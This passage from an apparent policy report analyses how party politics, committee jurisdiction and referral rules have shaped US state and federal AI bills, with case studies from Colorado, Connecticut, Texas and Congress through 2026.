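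| Autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% | Transport |

Only the party gaps on police and weapons are clear. The sample had roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance could move any gap by about 17 points in either direction. The low response rate adds an error of unknown size, because legislators who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

Agreement between the parties doesn't always help a sponsor. Few legislators in either party thought autonomous vehicles were more risky than beneficial, so a bill that permits them should attract support from both parties, and one that restricts them may attract little. The police figures would have been a poor predictor of the Colorado vote, where some Republicans supported limits on police technology.

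General attitudes to remedies did not reliably predict party positions on a specific bill either. About 45 percent of respondents supported requiring companies to perform risk assessments for some AI products, with no significant party difference. But the parties split completely over Colorado's insurance bill, which proposed a similar requirement for a named industry to address racial discrimination. On a broader question, 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation of AI, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

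The survey also asked legislators whose advice they valued. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social questions both parties ranked academics second on average. The facial-recognition hearings are consistent with this finding, though having six professors in support and only two opponents would help most bills.

### Party votes across more states

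Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found 181 AI bills in state legislatures from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They also collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls. Early votes on AI were less partisan than votes on other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall.

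Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes on bills that protected people from misuse of AI. There was no clear party pattern on the other bills, most of which promoted economic growth. The estimated chance of a yes vote on a protective bill was 99.8 percent for a Democrat and 84 percent for a Republican, so most Republicans still voted for these bills when they reached a final vote. Party conflict at that stage was seldom enough to defeat a bill.

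Parinandi and colleagues also found that members of the committee with jurisdiction were more likely than other legislators to vote for protective bills, though the effect was smaller than those of party and ideology. Committee members may have been persuaded by the hearings, amended the bill until they liked it, or joined the committee because they already cared about the subject. The votes are compatible with all three explanations, and the sample includes only bills that committees had let through.

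The categories are too broad to test whether Republicans object mainly to duties on business. Colorado's facial-recognition bill, for example, counts as protective although it regulated police and schools. The paper also describes Idaho's law as a ban on algorithmic bias in bail and sentencing, which fits the bill as introduced much better than the law that passed.

Both studies end in 2022. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, Parinandi called his study "already dated". Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which drew on bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, found that the parties were following their national positions, with Republicans favouring minimal regulation and Democrats favouring safeguards. The public may be less polarised than the parties. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues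 (2026) take as their premise that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why. A sponsor today should expect members to have more party guidance than Idaho's members had in 2019.

### Choices for a drafter

Each provision in these bills pointed to a policy area and had a price.

| Provision | Policy area it suggests | Main cost to the sponsor |
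| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that a public tool is free of bias before use (Idaho, first version) | Civil rights, criminal justice | Support from members who dispute the bias or doubt that anyone can test for it |
| Open records on a public tool (Idaho, final version) | Government transparency | Any duty to test the tool |
| Notice and consent for job applicants (Illinois 2019) | Employment, privacy | Any check on who gets hired |
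| Yearly reports on applicants' race (Illinois 2021) | Civil rights within employment law | Some Senate votes |
| Testing by private insurers for discrimination (Colorado 2021) | Insurance, civil rights | Republican votes and the industry's goodwill |
| A pause on purchases by police and schools (Colorado 2022) | Policing, education | Any control over private use |

In these bills, the words "bias" and "race" evoked existing party positions most strongly, and "transparency" did so least. A sponsor who wants a labour or commerce committee to treat a bill as routine would therefore write about notice, records and consent. Chaney removed both the word "bias" and the related duties. Removing the word alone would probably not achieve much, because opponents read the duties too.

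Who must comply with a bill also affects who supports and opposes it. A bill limited to public agencies avoids most business opposition, and it may attract conservatives who distrust government. But the agencies may oppose it, and they have easy access to legislators.

The enforcing agency affects both a bill's policy area and the strength of the law. Idaho named none and left enforcement to defendants, journalists and researchers who ask for the records. This suited a judiciary committee, because its members know discovery. Illinois gave its race data to a department concerned with economic development. A labour or civil rights agency would have been at least as natural a choice, and might have drawn more opposition from employers. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2019) took a middle course between Idaho's two versions. Written for the House Judiciary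 Committee's work on the bail bill that Clayton opposed, it would have required validation to "statistically minimize bias" and listed the state's Division of Criminal Justice among the bodies that could do the validation. An agency can carry out a duty to minimise bias more easily than a county can prove that no bias exists.

### What softening a bill costs

Softening a bill moves work from the user of a system to the people it affects. Under the first version of Idaho's bill, a county would have had to prove its tool was fair before using it. Under the enacted law, a defendant has to ask for the records and find someone who can interpret them. If a county never validates its tool, there may be no study to inspect. Illinois job applicants can refuse the software, but Ifeoma Ajunwa, then a professor at Cornell University, told TechTarget that consent means less when the person giving it needs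 the job.

Supporters of a soft bill often see it as a first step. Illinois is the best evidence, because the 2019 law gave Andrade a statute to amend. But he had also talked about letting applicants sue over discrimination, and two years later he had won only a reporting duty without a penalty. Flowers objected that a notice law can make a practice look approved while leaving its results unexamined, and that objection still stands. Jacobson and colleagues also raise the possibility that some Republicans supported light rules partly to head off stronger ones.

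Their study treats bipartisan support as the success to explain, but a sponsor may care more about what the law does. Democrats in Colorado passed the insurance law without Republican votes, and three years later the state enacted a general AI Act. Democrats in Illinois had a supermajority in 2019 and didn't need Republican votes, yet they accepted the chamber's change on deleting videos. Of the four cases, only Idaho's bill looks like it needed softening, because it barely got out of its first committee. Even there, nobody knows whether a bias test with a named agency and a workable standard would have passed. The evidence comes from a handful of enacted laws, and each time the framing changed, the remedy or the witnesses changed too. A drafter can use this evidence to anticipate objections, but it is too thin to show that a frame will win a vote.

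## What commerce, technology, judiciary and finance committees do with AI bills

A sponsor who words a bill to reach a judiciary committee rather than a commerce committee expects the two to treat it differently. Political scientists disagree about when they do, and AI bills since 2024 provide only modest evidence that the choice of committee matters. Bills from quite different committees contain similar exemptions, grace periods and test programmes, and sponsors, governors and party leaders made most of the important decisions.

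### Three accounts of committee behaviour

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued in the 1980s that members seek committee seats that matter to their districts. A member from a farming district asks for a seat on the agriculture committee, and a member whose voters work for insurers asks for the committee that handles insurance. Each committee fills up with people who care more about its subject than the rest of the chamber does. Other members defer to them and expect the same in return. The chamber could still rewrite a committee's bill on the floor, but it often doesn't. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast's 1987 article, explains that committee members can usually remove a floor amendment later in the conference committee, so other members have less reason to offer one.

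If this is right, a finance committee is likely to soften the duties an AI bill places on banks and insurers, and to vote differently on the bill than the full chamber does.

Keith Krehbiel argued in *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) that committees exist mainly to supply expertise. Legislators seldom know what a bill will do, so they rely on colleagues who have studied the subject. A majority of the chamber decides how much power committees get, and it has little reason to give a subject to members with unusual preferences, because it couldn't trust their advice. Krehbiel therefore expected most committees to resemble the chamber, and he expected the chamber to learn most when committee members who normally disagree support the same bill. On this view, committee and floor votes on AI bills should look alike, and a bill with unanimous committee support should usually pass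 on the floor.

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins emphasized the majority party in *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) and later work. Its members share a reputation with voters, and they give their leaders and chairs the power to protect it, chiefly by blocking floor votes on bills that would divide the party. On this account, an AI bill that splits the majority should stall whichever committee has it, and a bill that the leaders sponsor should move fast.

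All three accounts come from the study of Congress, and a single event can fit more than one. A chair who holds up a bill may be protecting a local employer, doubting the bill's merits or doing the Speaker a favour. The accounts are easier to tell apart when several committees handle versions of the same law, as in Colorado, or when the same committee tries repeatedly and gets different results, as in Connecticut.

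### Colorado: one law, written twice

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on April 10, 2024. Two weeks later, the committee replaced the whole text with a substitute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), and voted 3–2 to report the bill. After the Senate passed it, the House sent it to the Committee on State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs.

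That committee heard the bill the next evening. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses. One supported the bill. Four opposed it, including the state's AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, and the Denver chamber of commerce. Eleven wanted changes, among them insurers, bankers, hospitals, technology companies and the ACLU. The committee approved it 7–4. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it reluctantly and asked for revisions.

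The act required both developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to complete impact assessments and review each system every year. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) allowed only the attorney general to enforce these duties. Insurers complied automatically if they were subject to the state's rules on insurance algorithms, which grew out of its 2021 insurance law. Banks did too if their own regulators examined them under comparable guidance. So although the bill started in a judiciary committee, it created no new right to sue and left much of the financial industry to its existing regulators.

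| Bill | Committees and votes | Floor votes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 24-205 | Senate Judiciary 3–2; House State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs 7–4 | Senate 23–11; House 41–22 | Signed May 17, 2024 |
| SB 25-318 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology 5–2 to drop it | None | Died May 5, 2025 |
| SB25B-004 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology; both Appropriations committees | Senate 32–2; House 48–14 | Delayed the act to June 30, 2026 |
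| SB 26-189 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology 5–0; Senate Appropriations 7–0; House Judiciary 11–0; House Appropriations 10–1 | Senate 34–1; House 57–6 | Signed May 14, 2026 |

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and author of the 2024 act, made the first attempt to revise it. His SB 25-318 would have exempted some technologies and ended the duty of reasonable care. The Senate's business committee voted the bill down 5–2 (National Law Review, 2025), but Rodriguez, a member of the committee, had made the motion to kill it and voted for that motion (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2025). The technology industry, consumer advocates and legislators had failed to agree on a text.

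In August 2025, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI act on its agenda. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. The Senate's committee on state, veterans and military affairs rejected a repeal bill 3–2. *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted 8–3 to reduce another bill to a delay until October 2026.

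Rodriguez's SB25B-004 would have replaced the act with disclosure rules. On August 24, leading Democrats told colleagues they had the framework of a deal. The Colorado Sun reported that it began to collapse the next morning, mainly over how much liability developers and deployers should bear when their technology discriminates. The sponsors then cut the bill down so that it only delayed the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, an original cosponsor, took her name off it. She blamed large technology companies, telling The Colorado Sun that they "don't want to be responsible."

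The framework that broke the deadlock came from a working group outside the committees, formed that autumn by legislators, the governor's office, the attorney general's office and other interested groups. It published a proposal on March 17, 2026, though even the group's members thought the proposal needed more work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A bill based on those negotiations, SB 26-189, appeared on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. Its Senate sponsors were Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman.

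The new act drops the impact assessments. Developers must give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must tell people when they use a covered system. Someone who receives an adverse decision can get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and ask for human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation (a "cure period") before suing, if a fix is possible.

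The act also addresses the dispute that sank the August deal. The act creates no new right to sue but sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it voids contract clauses that would make another company pay for a firm's own discriminatory use of the technology.

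The rewrite passed through a business committee in the Senate, which fits the idea that business committees soften AI bills. But the House Judiciary Committee approved it 11–0, and the same Senate committee had dropped a softer text a year earlier. By 2026, though, a federal lawsuit was challenging the 2024 act, and the June 30 deadline was close. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general had promised not to enforce the act that summer. The two most powerful members of the Senate were also sponsoring the replacement, and Cox and McCubbins would have expected it to pass quickly, as it did.

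The votes fit Krehbiel's account. In 2024, 60 percent of the Senate committee voted yes, as did 68 percent of senators voting on the floor. The House shares were 64 percent in committee and 65 percent on the floor. In 2026, both policy committees were unanimous and both chambers passed the bill with at least 90 percent of the vote. This is weak evidence, since a committee with the same party balance as its chamber would produce similar figures even if it had no expertise.

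Companies never had to comply with the 2024 act, and the new one takes effect on January 1, 2027. The debate has since moved to the attorney general's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between final rules and compliance. If the attorney general lacks the power to grant that, the Chamber wants the rules to include a policy of lenient enforcement with its own cure mechanism. Business groups ask whichever body is writing the text for time to comply and a chance to fix mistakes.

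### Connecticut: one committee, three attempts

Connecticut's committees include members of both chambers. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, co-chairs the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection and is the state's closest equivalent to a commerce committee. In 2023 he won passage of a law on the state government's own use of AI. His next bill, SB 2, would have regulated companies.

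The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 in 2024 and a new version in 2025. Both times, Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and House Speaker Matt Ritter declined to hold a vote, though both men are Democrats, like the Senate majority. Late amendments in 2025 weakened the duties to assess systems every year and reduce discrimination, but Lamont still opposed the bill. His chief innovation officer thought it was too early for a state with 1 percent of the US population to be among the first to regulate AI, according to CT Mirror (2025).

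The Judiciary Committee also voted on SB 2 in 2025, and two Republicans and a Democrat spoke against it there. The committee approved SB 1484, a separate bill against algorithmic discrimination in the workplace, but that bill went no further. Neither bill became law, although each had won a committee's approval.

On April 2, 2026, Maroney's committee reported a different bill, SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Maroney later replaced the whole text on the Senate floor with one that he and Lamont had agreed on. The new text incorporated parts of two of the governor's bills, including a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new products under relaxed rules, and rules on young people's use of social media and chatbots. The Senate passed it 32–4 and the House 131–17 (CT Mirror, 2026). Lamont announced on June 2 that he had signed it.

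The law covers more subjects than SB 2 but requires less of employers. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the law's hiring rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination". The employment duties apply only to systems that employers deploy from October 2027.

Maroney and his committee worked on the subject throughout, so the type of committee can't explain why SB 2 failed and SB 5 passed. The deal with the governor is a much better explanation. Ritter's refusal to call SB 2 fits Cox and McCubbins, because a vote would have set House Democrats against their own governor. Krehbiel's account fits the House debate on SB 5, which opened with about an hour of questions and answers between General Law members. One Democratic member and one Republican member did much of the talking,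 and both supported the bill.

### Texas: the sponsor chairs the committee

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, led a Texas House select committee on AI before the 2025 session. His HB 1709 resembled Colorado's 2024 act. According to Nord's *Other States' Artificial Intelligence Governance Legislation* (2025), a memo for Wyoming legislators, the bill would have required annual impact assessments of high-risk AI systems and policies to reduce bias, with fines of $50,000 to $100,000. It would also have created a regulatory sandbox and a state AI council.

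On March 14, 2025, the House referred HB 1709 to its new Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which handled technology and AI as well as government waste. The bill never left the committee, and Capriglione, the committee's chair, moved ahead with a narrower bill, HB 149.

According to the minutes of the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency (2025), its chair, Capriglione, presented HB 149 on March 26 while the Democratic vice chair, Salman Bhojani, presided. On April 2, with Capriglione presiding, Bhojani offered a complete substitute, which the committee adopted without objection before reporting the bill 13–0. Texas Policy Research's *House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency* lists eight Republicans and five Democrats on the committee. The committee voted out 79 of the 172 bills it received, so slightly more than half did not get out of committee.

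HB 149 drops the general duties on high-risk systems and instead prohibits particular uses, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. It keeps the council and the sandbox, and gives a company 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025. In a message from the Office of the Texas Governor, he explained that he was signing partly because nobody yet knew whether Congress would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

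HB 1709 died in committee because its sponsor, Capriglione, was also the chair and chose to advance his other, narrower bill. The committee may have shaped the final text through the substitute, but the large cut came earlier, when Capriglione introduced the narrower bill. The test programme also came from him, since it was already in HB 1709 when the technology committee received it.

### Two federal bills on sexual deepfakes

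The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, sponsored it, and to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House passed it 409–2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

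The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make, share or request the images. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the images are connected with assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to sue, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Platforms would face no new liability. The bill's lead Senate sponsor, Richard Durbin, is the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, which received it in May 2025.

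| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate committee | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Judiciary |
| Who bears the duty | Publishers of images, and platforms | People who make, share or request images |
| Enforcement | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | Victims, through lawsuits |
| Position in December 2026 | Law since May 2025 | Through the Senate, waiting in the House |

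The two remedies match what each committee normally handles, but the sponsors wrote them into the bills before referral. TAKE IT DOWN amends the Communications Act, a commerce committee statute, and relies on an agency that the committee oversees. DEFIANCE extends a 2022 federal right to sue over real intimate images. Cruz and Durbin each wrote a bill that suited the committee where he had the most influence. The Senate Judiciary Committee did not act on Durbin's bill. On January 13, 2026, the Senate took the bill from the committee by unanimous consent and passed it without amendment, according to wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*.

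Judiciary committees can also regulate platforms. In June 2026, Senate Judiciary unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. The bill would require platforms to remove unauthorized copies, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). So the removal requirement in the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not, by itself, have kept that bill out of Judiciary.

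The committee's role might explain more in the House, where DEFIANCE is stuck. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads a companion bill there with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. The bill has been in the House Judiciary Committee since May 2025, and the committee has not scheduled a markup. In July 2026, its chair, Jim Jordan, called the proposal "very important" but gave no date for action.

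Another explanation comes from four people working on the bill, who told Politico that Republican leaders were blocking it to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run, as Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed. The sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so their account deserves some caution, though Lee, the lead Republican, did voice "growing concern" about the delay. The sources' account would fit Cox and McCubbins, because the obstacle would be the majority party's interest rather than the committee members' views.

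House procedure also supports this explanation. The version that passed the Senate is at the Speaker's desk and has not been referred to the Judiciary Committee, so Republican leaders could bring it to the floor without Jordan's help. With nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties and no recorded opposition in the Senate, it would have a good chance of getting the two-thirds vote it needs under the House's fast procedure.

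NO FAKES suggests that the sponsor's party may not explain the delay. Its lead House sponsor, Maria Elvira Salazar, is a Republican, but House Judiciary had not taken it up by late June 2026, according to Holland & Knight. The committee has been slow with both parties' deepfake bills and may have other priorities. Still, NO FAKES is more contentious, and some senators who voted for it in committee worried about its effect on free speech.

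The White House also treated the bills differently. First lady Melania Trump campaigned for TAKE IT DOWN, which probably helped it more in a Republican House than its committee did. Paris Hilton, who has campaigned for DEFIANCE as a victim of deepfakes, returned to the Capitol on November 17, 2026, to ask for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

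### How the four types of committee compare

These bills allow a rough comparison. The second column of the table describes general tendencies in legislatures, and the other columns compare expected changes with actual AI bills. Several of the provisions were already in the bills when they reached committee.

| Committee type | Typical members and witnesses | Expected changes | A bill that fits | A bill that doesn't |
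| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce or business | Members close to local employers; chambers of commerce, industry and consumer groups | Exemptions, cure periods | Colorado SB 26-189: accommodations for several industries, 60 days to cure | TAKE IT DOWN: criminal penalties and a 48-hour deadline |
| Technology | Members interested in the subject; developers, state technology officials, academics | Study bodies, test programmes | Texas HB 149: AI council and sandbox | Connecticut SB 5: sandbox, through a consumer protection committee |
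| Judiciary | Many lawyers; civil rights groups, prosecutors, trial lawyers | Liability, private lawsuits | DEFIANCE: victims can sue | Colorado SB 24-205: only the attorney general enforces |
| Finance or insurance | Members with banks or insurers in their districts; industry groups, regulators | Supervision by an existing regulator | Maryland HB 820: limits on AI in health insurers' decisions | Colorado SB 24-205: defers to financial regulators without going through a finance committee |

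The judiciary row has the best support at the federal level, where the DEFIANCE and NO FAKES Acts both rely on lawsuits. Its support in the states is weak. New Mexico's House Judiciary Committee approved HB 60 in February 2025, but the bill relied on the state's Department of Justice and on duties much like Colorado's. The legislature adjourned before the full House voted on it.

Cure periods have no clear connection to commerce committees. Texas put one in a bill that went through a technology committee. Colorado's 2024 act, from Judiciary, gave companies a defence if they found and corrected their own violations and followed a recognized risk framework. A cure period may reduce business opposition, but it doesn't remove it. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's HB 2094 in March 2025, partly out of concern for start-ups and small businesses, even though the bill included a 45-day grace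 period.

Committees with different jurisdictions can hear from many of the same witnesses. Colorado's chamber of commerce, technology association, hospital association, ACLU and Boulder labour council testified on the 2024 act before a House committee on state affairs. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), from the Senate's business committee, lists all five again. The ACLU, the hospitals and the technology association went from asking for amendments in 2024 to supporting the 2026 bill, and the labour council went from opposition to asking for amendments. None of the 23 witnesses in 2026 opposed the bill. The same groups will probably testify on any AI bill that affects most of the economy, whichever committee hears it.

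In most of these cases, individual members matter more than the type of committee. Capriglione and Maroney chaired the committees that heard their bills. In Colorado, sponsors sat on three of the committees that voted on the act or its revisions, and two of them moved to advance their own bill. In Congress, Brett Guthrie, who chairs House Energy and Commerce, sponsored the KIDS Act, an online safety package that includes disclosure rules for chatbots. The House passed it in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). This pattern resembles the self-selection that Shepsle and Weingast described, though these members seem to have been drawn by the subject as much as by any industry in their districts.

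The finance row has the least support. Maryland's HB 820 is a health insurance bill, and the Maryland Senate normally sends such bills to its Finance Committee. MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* counted 65 bills on insurers' use of AI in 26 states in the first half of 2025. Eleven had left the chamber where they started, and only HB 820 had become law. Bills on software that sets rents did slightly worse, with five of 51 leaving their first chamber and none becoming law, so the insurance figures are weak evidence that insurance committees are especially resistant. The count also does not separate bills that died in committee from those that died on the floor, and some legislatures were still in session.

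## Getting a bill through more than one committee

The bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Texas mostly faced one policy committee at a time. An AI bill in the US House may have to satisfy several at once, each with its own chair, staff and calendar, and early research found that such bills did worse than others. The House's AI bills of 2026 fit this pattern less well than they seem to, because one chair or one party leader could have advanced most of them. Committees approved many of these bills, but House leaders did not bring them to the floor.

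### How the House came to share bills

Until 1975, the House sent each bill to a single committee. A select committee under Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, proposed redrawing committee boundaries to group related subjects together. Members whose committees would lose subjects resisted, and in October 1974 the House adopted a milder plan that left most boundaries alone. The plan did allow the Speaker to refer a bill to more than one committee when their claims overlapped.

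The new rule allowed three methods, which the FRONTIER Act can illustrate. In a joint referral, the Speaker would send the whole bill to Energy and Commerce and to Science on the same day, with neither in charge. In a split referral, the Speaker would divide the bill, sending the licensing provisions to one committee and the testing provisions to the other. In a sequential referral, Judiciary might get 30 days to examine the criminal penalties after Energy and Commerce finished its work. Split referrals are rare, partly because few bills divide so cleanly. The FRONTIER Act's definitions, for instance, apply to the whole bill.

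Joint referral left no single committee responsible for finishing work on a bill. When Republicans took control of the House in January 1995, they abolished joint referral and required the Speaker to name a primary committee. Other committees now receive the bill "in addition". Since 2003, the Speaker has been allowed, in extraordinary circumstances, to refer a bill without naming a primary committee.

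Like a joint referral, an additional referral puts the bill before several committees on the same day, but a primary committee leads and the Speaker sets the time limits for the others. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' action record, for example, the FRONTIER Act went to Science "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker". The Speaker seldom sets that period until the primary committee reports. If an additional committee has not acted when the time runs out, the Speaker discharges it, and the bill moves on without its approval.

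An additional committee can also waive its claim to a bill. Its chair writes to the chair of the primary committee, agreeing not to hold the bill up, and the primary chair writes back that the waiver won't count against the additional committee's jurisdiction. The letters usually go into the committee report or the *Congressional Record*. The chair who waives often gets a change to the text first, or support for a seat at any later negotiation with the Senate. The assurance about jurisdiction also matters if King is right that committees gain and lose jurisdiction over subjects by precedent.

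Waivers make a long referral list less of an obstacle than it looks. Several of the twelve committees that received H.R. 5388 probably had jurisdiction over only a few lines of it, so their chairs would have had little reason to hold a markup. The primary committee can still stall a bill, because it normally has no deadline to act, and the time limits for the additional committees don't start until it does.

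### What researchers found, and when

In *One Bill, Many Committees* (1988), Roger Davidson, Walter Oleszek and Thomas Kephart studied roughly the first decade of the new rule. They found that shared bills were a growing part of the House's work and were less likely than other bills to get out of committee and pass. This may be because each added committee is another chance to fail. Shared bills may also have been harder to pass to begin with, because they covered more subjects and upset more lobbies. A comparison of success rates can't separate the two explanations.

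Melissa Collie and Joseph Cooper's 1989 chapter, *Multiple Referral and the "New" Committee System*, focused on committee power more than on the odds for a single bill. It argued that committees had lost much of their autonomy because a chair who once controlled a subject now had to bargain with rivals. Garry Young and Cooper extended the argument in *Multiple Referral and the Transformation of House Decision Making* (1993). The Speaker gained power as committees lost it, since someone had to set deadlines and settle disputes.

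The Rules Committee gained for a similar reason. If two committees report different versions of a bill, somebody has to decide which one the House will debate. In *Managing Uncertainty in the House of Representatives* (1988), Stanley Bach and Steven Smith connected bills shared between committees with the more elaborate terms of debate that the Rules Committee was writing by the 1980s. Barbara Sinclair's *Unorthodox Lawmaking*, first published in 1997, describes how party leaders then increasingly rewrote bills after the committees had finished with them, partly because several committees had produced texts that didn't fit together.

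Davidson and his colleagues measured success rates in a House that still used joint referral, so their results are weak evidence about a bill introduced in 2026. The 1995 rule probably reduced the penalty for multiple referral by giving one committee the lead, but it may also have made a hostile primary chair more dangerous to a bill. It is uncertain how large the penalty is now, or whether it still exists, and Sinclair's account suggests that it depends a good deal on whether the leaders want the bill.

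Two health care bills suggest that a bill is more likely to pass the House when committee chairs coordinate. In 1994, two of the three main House committees working on President Clinton's plan approved versions of it. Energy and Commerce could not agree on one, and the plan never reached the House floor. In 2009, the chairs of the same three committees agreed on a single bill with party leaders before introducing it. All three committees approved it with different amendments, the leaders merged the versions, and the House passed the result 220–215. Democrats held about the same number of House seats both times, but in 2009 they also remembered the 1994 failure, so coordination among the chairs was not the only difference.

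### Three committees, each approving half

Suppose a bill needs approval from three committees, and each independently approves half the bills it receives. The bill's chance of getting through all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. With twelve committees, it would be one in 4,096.

Committees don't decide independently, though. The same party holds all the chairs, and the same leaders and lobbyists talk to every committee. Suppose that half of all bills are party priorities, and that each committee approves 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each committee would still approve half of all bills. But a priority would get through all three committees 72.9 percent of the time and any other bill 0.1 percent of the time. The average is 36.5 percent, almost three times the 12.5 percent expected if the committees decided independently.

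Deadlines and waivers raise a bill's chances again, because additional committees don't have to approve it. If the primary committee approves half its bills, and two additional committees each let nine in ten proceed, a bill's chance of getting past all three is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5 percent.

| Assumption about the three committees | Chance of getting through |
| --- | --- |
| Each must approve, and they decide independently | 12.5% |
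| Each must approve, and they favour the same priorities | 36.5% |
| Only the primary committee must approve; the other two rarely obstruct | 40.5% |
| All three follow the same leaders' decision | 50% |

These figures are invented, but the order of the rows should hold for real committees. A sponsor whose bill must pass three committees has more to gain from one party leader's support than from modestly better odds in any single committee.

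Success rates can also hide the harm done by extra committees, because leaders care more about broad bills, and broad bills go to more committees. If a second committee halved every bill's chances, the success rate would fall from 40 percent to 20 for leaders' priorities and from 4 percent to 2 for other bills. If priorities made up one in ten single-committee bills and four in ten shared bills, 7.6 percent of single-committee bills and 9.2 percent of shared bills would succeed. Shared bills would do better as a group even though sharing hurt every one of them. Finding no gap therefore doesn't show that extra committees are harmless, and the gap that Davidson and his colleagues did find is more striking if the shared bills of their period included many priorities.

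### A chain of committees in North Carolina

In some state legislatures, a bill's chance of clearing its committees is closer to the product of its chances in each one, because these legislatures send bills through committees one after another and name no primary committee. North Carolina's House often lists the full sequence in a bill's first referral: one policy committee, then a second, and then usually the Committee on Rules, Calendar, and Operations of the House. The bill stops if any of them doesn't approve it.

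House Bill 934, a 2025 proposal on deepfakes and AI developer liability, passed two committees and stayed in a third, the rules committee. The two approvals were weaker evidence of support than a count of committee votes would suggest, because a rules committee at the end of the sequence mostly decides which bills get floor time, and the Speaker chooses its chair. Two policy committees can therefore approve a bill that the leadership doesn't want to bring to a vote.

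There is too little on record to determine why HB 934 stopped advancing. Leaders may have disliked it, other bills may have taken priority, or someone may have been waiting to see whether Congress would preempt state AI laws.

### The House from March to July 2026

On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration published a framework for federal AI legislation that asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but would not regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter.

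The same day, Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and the chairs of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science promised to act on the framework. Their statement, the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), was a hopeful sign for avoiding disputes over jurisdiction, since it put the three committees with the strongest claims to AI legislation behind one goal. The committee chairs working on health care in 2009 had gone further and agreed on a bill.

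The first large bipartisan text came from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, neither of whom chaired any of those committees. On June 4, they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

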